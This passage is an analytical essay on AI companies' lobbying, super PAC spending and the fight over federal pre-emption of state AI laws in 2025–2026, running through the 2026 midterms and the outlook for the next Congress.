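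In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Fortune (2025) called it "another win for the industry". But a president cannot overturn a state law without a court ruling or an act of Congress. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal pre-emption move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut still passed its AI law five months after the order.

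In June 2026, Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most serious attempt at a compromise, a 269-page draft. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

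The draft resembled the 1965 bargain over cigarette labels, in which Congress required a weak warning and barred stronger ones. But the draft's regular audits would be a real burden, and its freeze on state laws would end after three years. Whether it was a good trade for safety advocates depends mostly on what the states would have passed in that time. If the states were going to keep copying SB 53, advocates would have given up little in return for the audits.

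### Fifty sets of rules, and China

The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that companies cannot follow conflicting rules in every state. If each of the fifty states required separate paperwork costing $200,000 a year, a company would pay $10 million a year. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it might bankrupt a start-up.

This argument is weak against the laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York copied much of its approach. The argument is more convincing for state rules on how businesses use AI in hiring or medicine, because those can apply to small firms and differ more from state to state. Even there, a strict federal law would meet the demand for uniformity as well as a weak one.

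The industry also says that regulation could help China overtake the United States. A spokesman for Leading the Future, the largest network of pro-industry super PACs, called for a "clear, consistent national framework" to help "win the race against China", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. This is a serious objection to a long pause that Chinese labs would ignore, but a much weaker one to requiring companies to publish a safety plan, which takes a few employees some weeks to prepare.

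Some of the industry has also wanted to sell China technology that would help it compete in AI. NOTUS counts Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China as a major win for the industry. Nvidia gains from those sales even if they help Chinese labs catch up with its American customers. Anthropic has opposed the sales.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge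 Sums* (2026) puts spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million over three months earlier in the year.

For such rich companies, these sums are as puzzlingly small as the campaign contributions Ansolabehere and colleagues studied. This may be partly because companies that are already free to build what they like have little to ask the government for.

The totals also combine lobbying on different subjects and by companies on different sides of the regulation debate. Meta lobbies on children's safety and privacy as well as AI, and federal reports leave out state lobbying. Anthropic, the lab that has most often supported regulation, outspent its main rival, OpenAI, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*,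 which cites the *Financial Times*.

POGO quotes the head of a safety group as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That was a fair description of the fight over SB 1047, but it was no longer accurate by 2026.

### Who pays for the super PACs

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the network set out to block state rules and punish the legislators who proposed them.

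Leading the Future copied a method that had worked for cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 their super PAC, Fairshake, helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and other politicians took notice. Josh Vlasto, who had advised Fairshake, became one of Leading the Future's two leaders.

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months after Leading the Future and supports candidates who want stronger rules. Amodei gave it $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also contributed. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related nonprofit that can lobby and advertise on issues.

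Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action millions of dollars that the group may not spend on elections, though it is unclear whether this condition covers all $40 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to a super PAC that backs Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

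Both statements can be true. Suppose a nonprofit has $10 million that it can spend on anything and plans to use it for advertisements about AI policy. If a company gives it another $10 million restricted to such advertisements, the nonprofit can pay for them with the new money and spend its original $10 million on elections. Candidates can benefit this way even though none of the company's money reaches them. Nobody outside the group can tell how much this happened.

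Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts to such groups from AI companies and a few of their executives and investors. The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, treats the gifts as one industry's attempt to buy influence. The donors are very few, as Olson would expect, but they backed opposing policies, so their gifts partly cancelled out.

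### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent more than that to elect him. Rogelberg's total of $27 million apparently includes spending by other groups that favored regulation.

Bores lost in June 2026 to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who got 39% of the vote. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules. He told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the AI money may not have changed the result.

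A campaign like this might still succeed by frightening other politicians. If spending $8 million on one race persuades 40 legislators not to sponsor a bill, it costs $200,000 per legislator. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

Bores's defeat will deter other politicians only if they believe that AI money caused it and that nobody will defend them. Public First's spending gave them reason to doubt the second. Its founder, Brad Carson, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop being afraid of the subject. He also wanted a winner to point to, but Bores lost.

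### The retreat and the November results

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

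Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. The networks may also have preferred to help candidates who were already going to win, since a new member of Congress will probably take a donor's call whether or not the donor's money affected the result. The advertisements did not always try to persuade voters about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

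Leading the Future's largest spending in a contested race was $4.8 million, by Stan's count, to support the Republican Darline Graham for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Candidates the network backed also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Many reports that month grouped AI with cryptocurrency. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts their total spending at $250 million, but $170 million of that came from crypto groups. They lost the most expensive race, in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat despite $64 million of crypto money.

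That leaves about $80 million for AI. Gage's total is slightly lower, at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more. The companies' opponents spent more largely because one of the leading labs and its employees funded them.

It is tempting to conclude that voters punished the industry's candidates. But Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and the results in the races Gage names follow party much more closely than AI policy:

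| | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

Party alone correctly predicts 12 of these 13 results. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Two other groups attack candidates friendly to the industry. All 11 of their targets lost, but nearly all were Republicans. Because of the Democratic wave, these races can't show how much AI money, or anger about it, affected the results.

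Scott Wiener's victory will matter whatever its cause. He wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and he won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047.

### What voters think and how much they care

Americans have favored AI rules for years. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 80% supported safety rules, and in a March 2026 NBC poll, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. NOTUS cites a Pew survey in which Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI.

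An opinion affects a legislator's career only if people vote based on it. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and Rogelberg reports that AI ranked 29th, although it had risen more than any other issue. The survey came before the summer's arguments over hacking and data centers. In a November NBC exit poll, which Gage cites secondhand, 56% said that AI and data centers had been a major or crucial factor in how they voted.

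The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but can rank only one first. The exit poll also asked about data centers, and a voter worried about her electricity bill may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the congressional vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view seems more likely, because a swing that large usually reflects feelings about the president and the economy. AI may have contributed to those feelings, though, particularly by raising worries about jobs and prices.

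### A divided industry or an attentive public

The theory predicted outcomes well when the companies needed only inaction, but poorly when they needed Congress to act. There are still no federal limits on frontier models, and the strongest state provisions failed or were dropped. But when the companies asked Congress for pre-emption in 2025, they failed twice, despite a friendly president and Republican majorities in both houses. The clearest successes among their own requests, the executive order and the chip sales, needed only the president's agreement.

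Much of this would be expected even if neither side had special power, because any law is hard to pass. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the exceptions. Legislators passed them despite industry opposition, so something must have offset the companies' advantages in those cases.

Division within the industry is one possible explanation for SB 53's passage and the moratorium's defeat. Anthropic supported SB 53 and opposed the moratorium, which made it harder for other companies to say that safety rules were unworkable. But the industry was also divided over SB 1047, which failed even though Musk supported it and Anthropic cautiously favored the final version. Public First's money cannot explain the Senate's vote against the moratorium in July 2025, because neither network of super PACs existed yet.

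Public attention explains that vote better. The moratorium would have overridden state laws on children's safety and faked recordings of musicians, and many people understood and liked those laws. Governors and attorneys general of both parties also had their own authority to defend. By contrast, the most important changes to the RAISE Act came in private talks between the governor's office and legislators, months after most reporters had stopped covering the bill. Culpepper found a similar pattern in hostile takeovers, where managers did best when the public wasn't paying attention.

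With so few cases, it is easy to find a pattern in hindsight. The two explanations, public attention and the split among the labs, also overlap, since a public argument between companies is news. But attention seems to have done more to stop pre-emption, while the split later led to funding for a campaign to defend politicians who wanted rules. Kovacevich argues that Leading the Future would not have existed if Anthropic had not promoted state laws, so the split may have increased the money on both sides.

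### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. On December 1, Trahan argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party should not wait until 2028 to pass guardrails. Investors seem to expect a change, as technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). But much of their fear was about limits on data centers rather than safety tests. Goldman Sachs warned that moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned American capacity.

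Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong bill early in the year, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. That would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the current Congress. He thinks companies will soften their opposition because they now have to work with Democrats. Amodei's November plan for testing and waiting periods gives legislators a starting point, though critics call it an attempt at regulatory capture.

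Others are less sure. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, write that Democrats won without agreeing on what to do about AI, and that some new members come from conservative states. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes the threat of a veto will force Congress to settle for a light-touch bill.

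A veto is much harder to overcome than the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. They would then need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and everyone voted, they would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override him.
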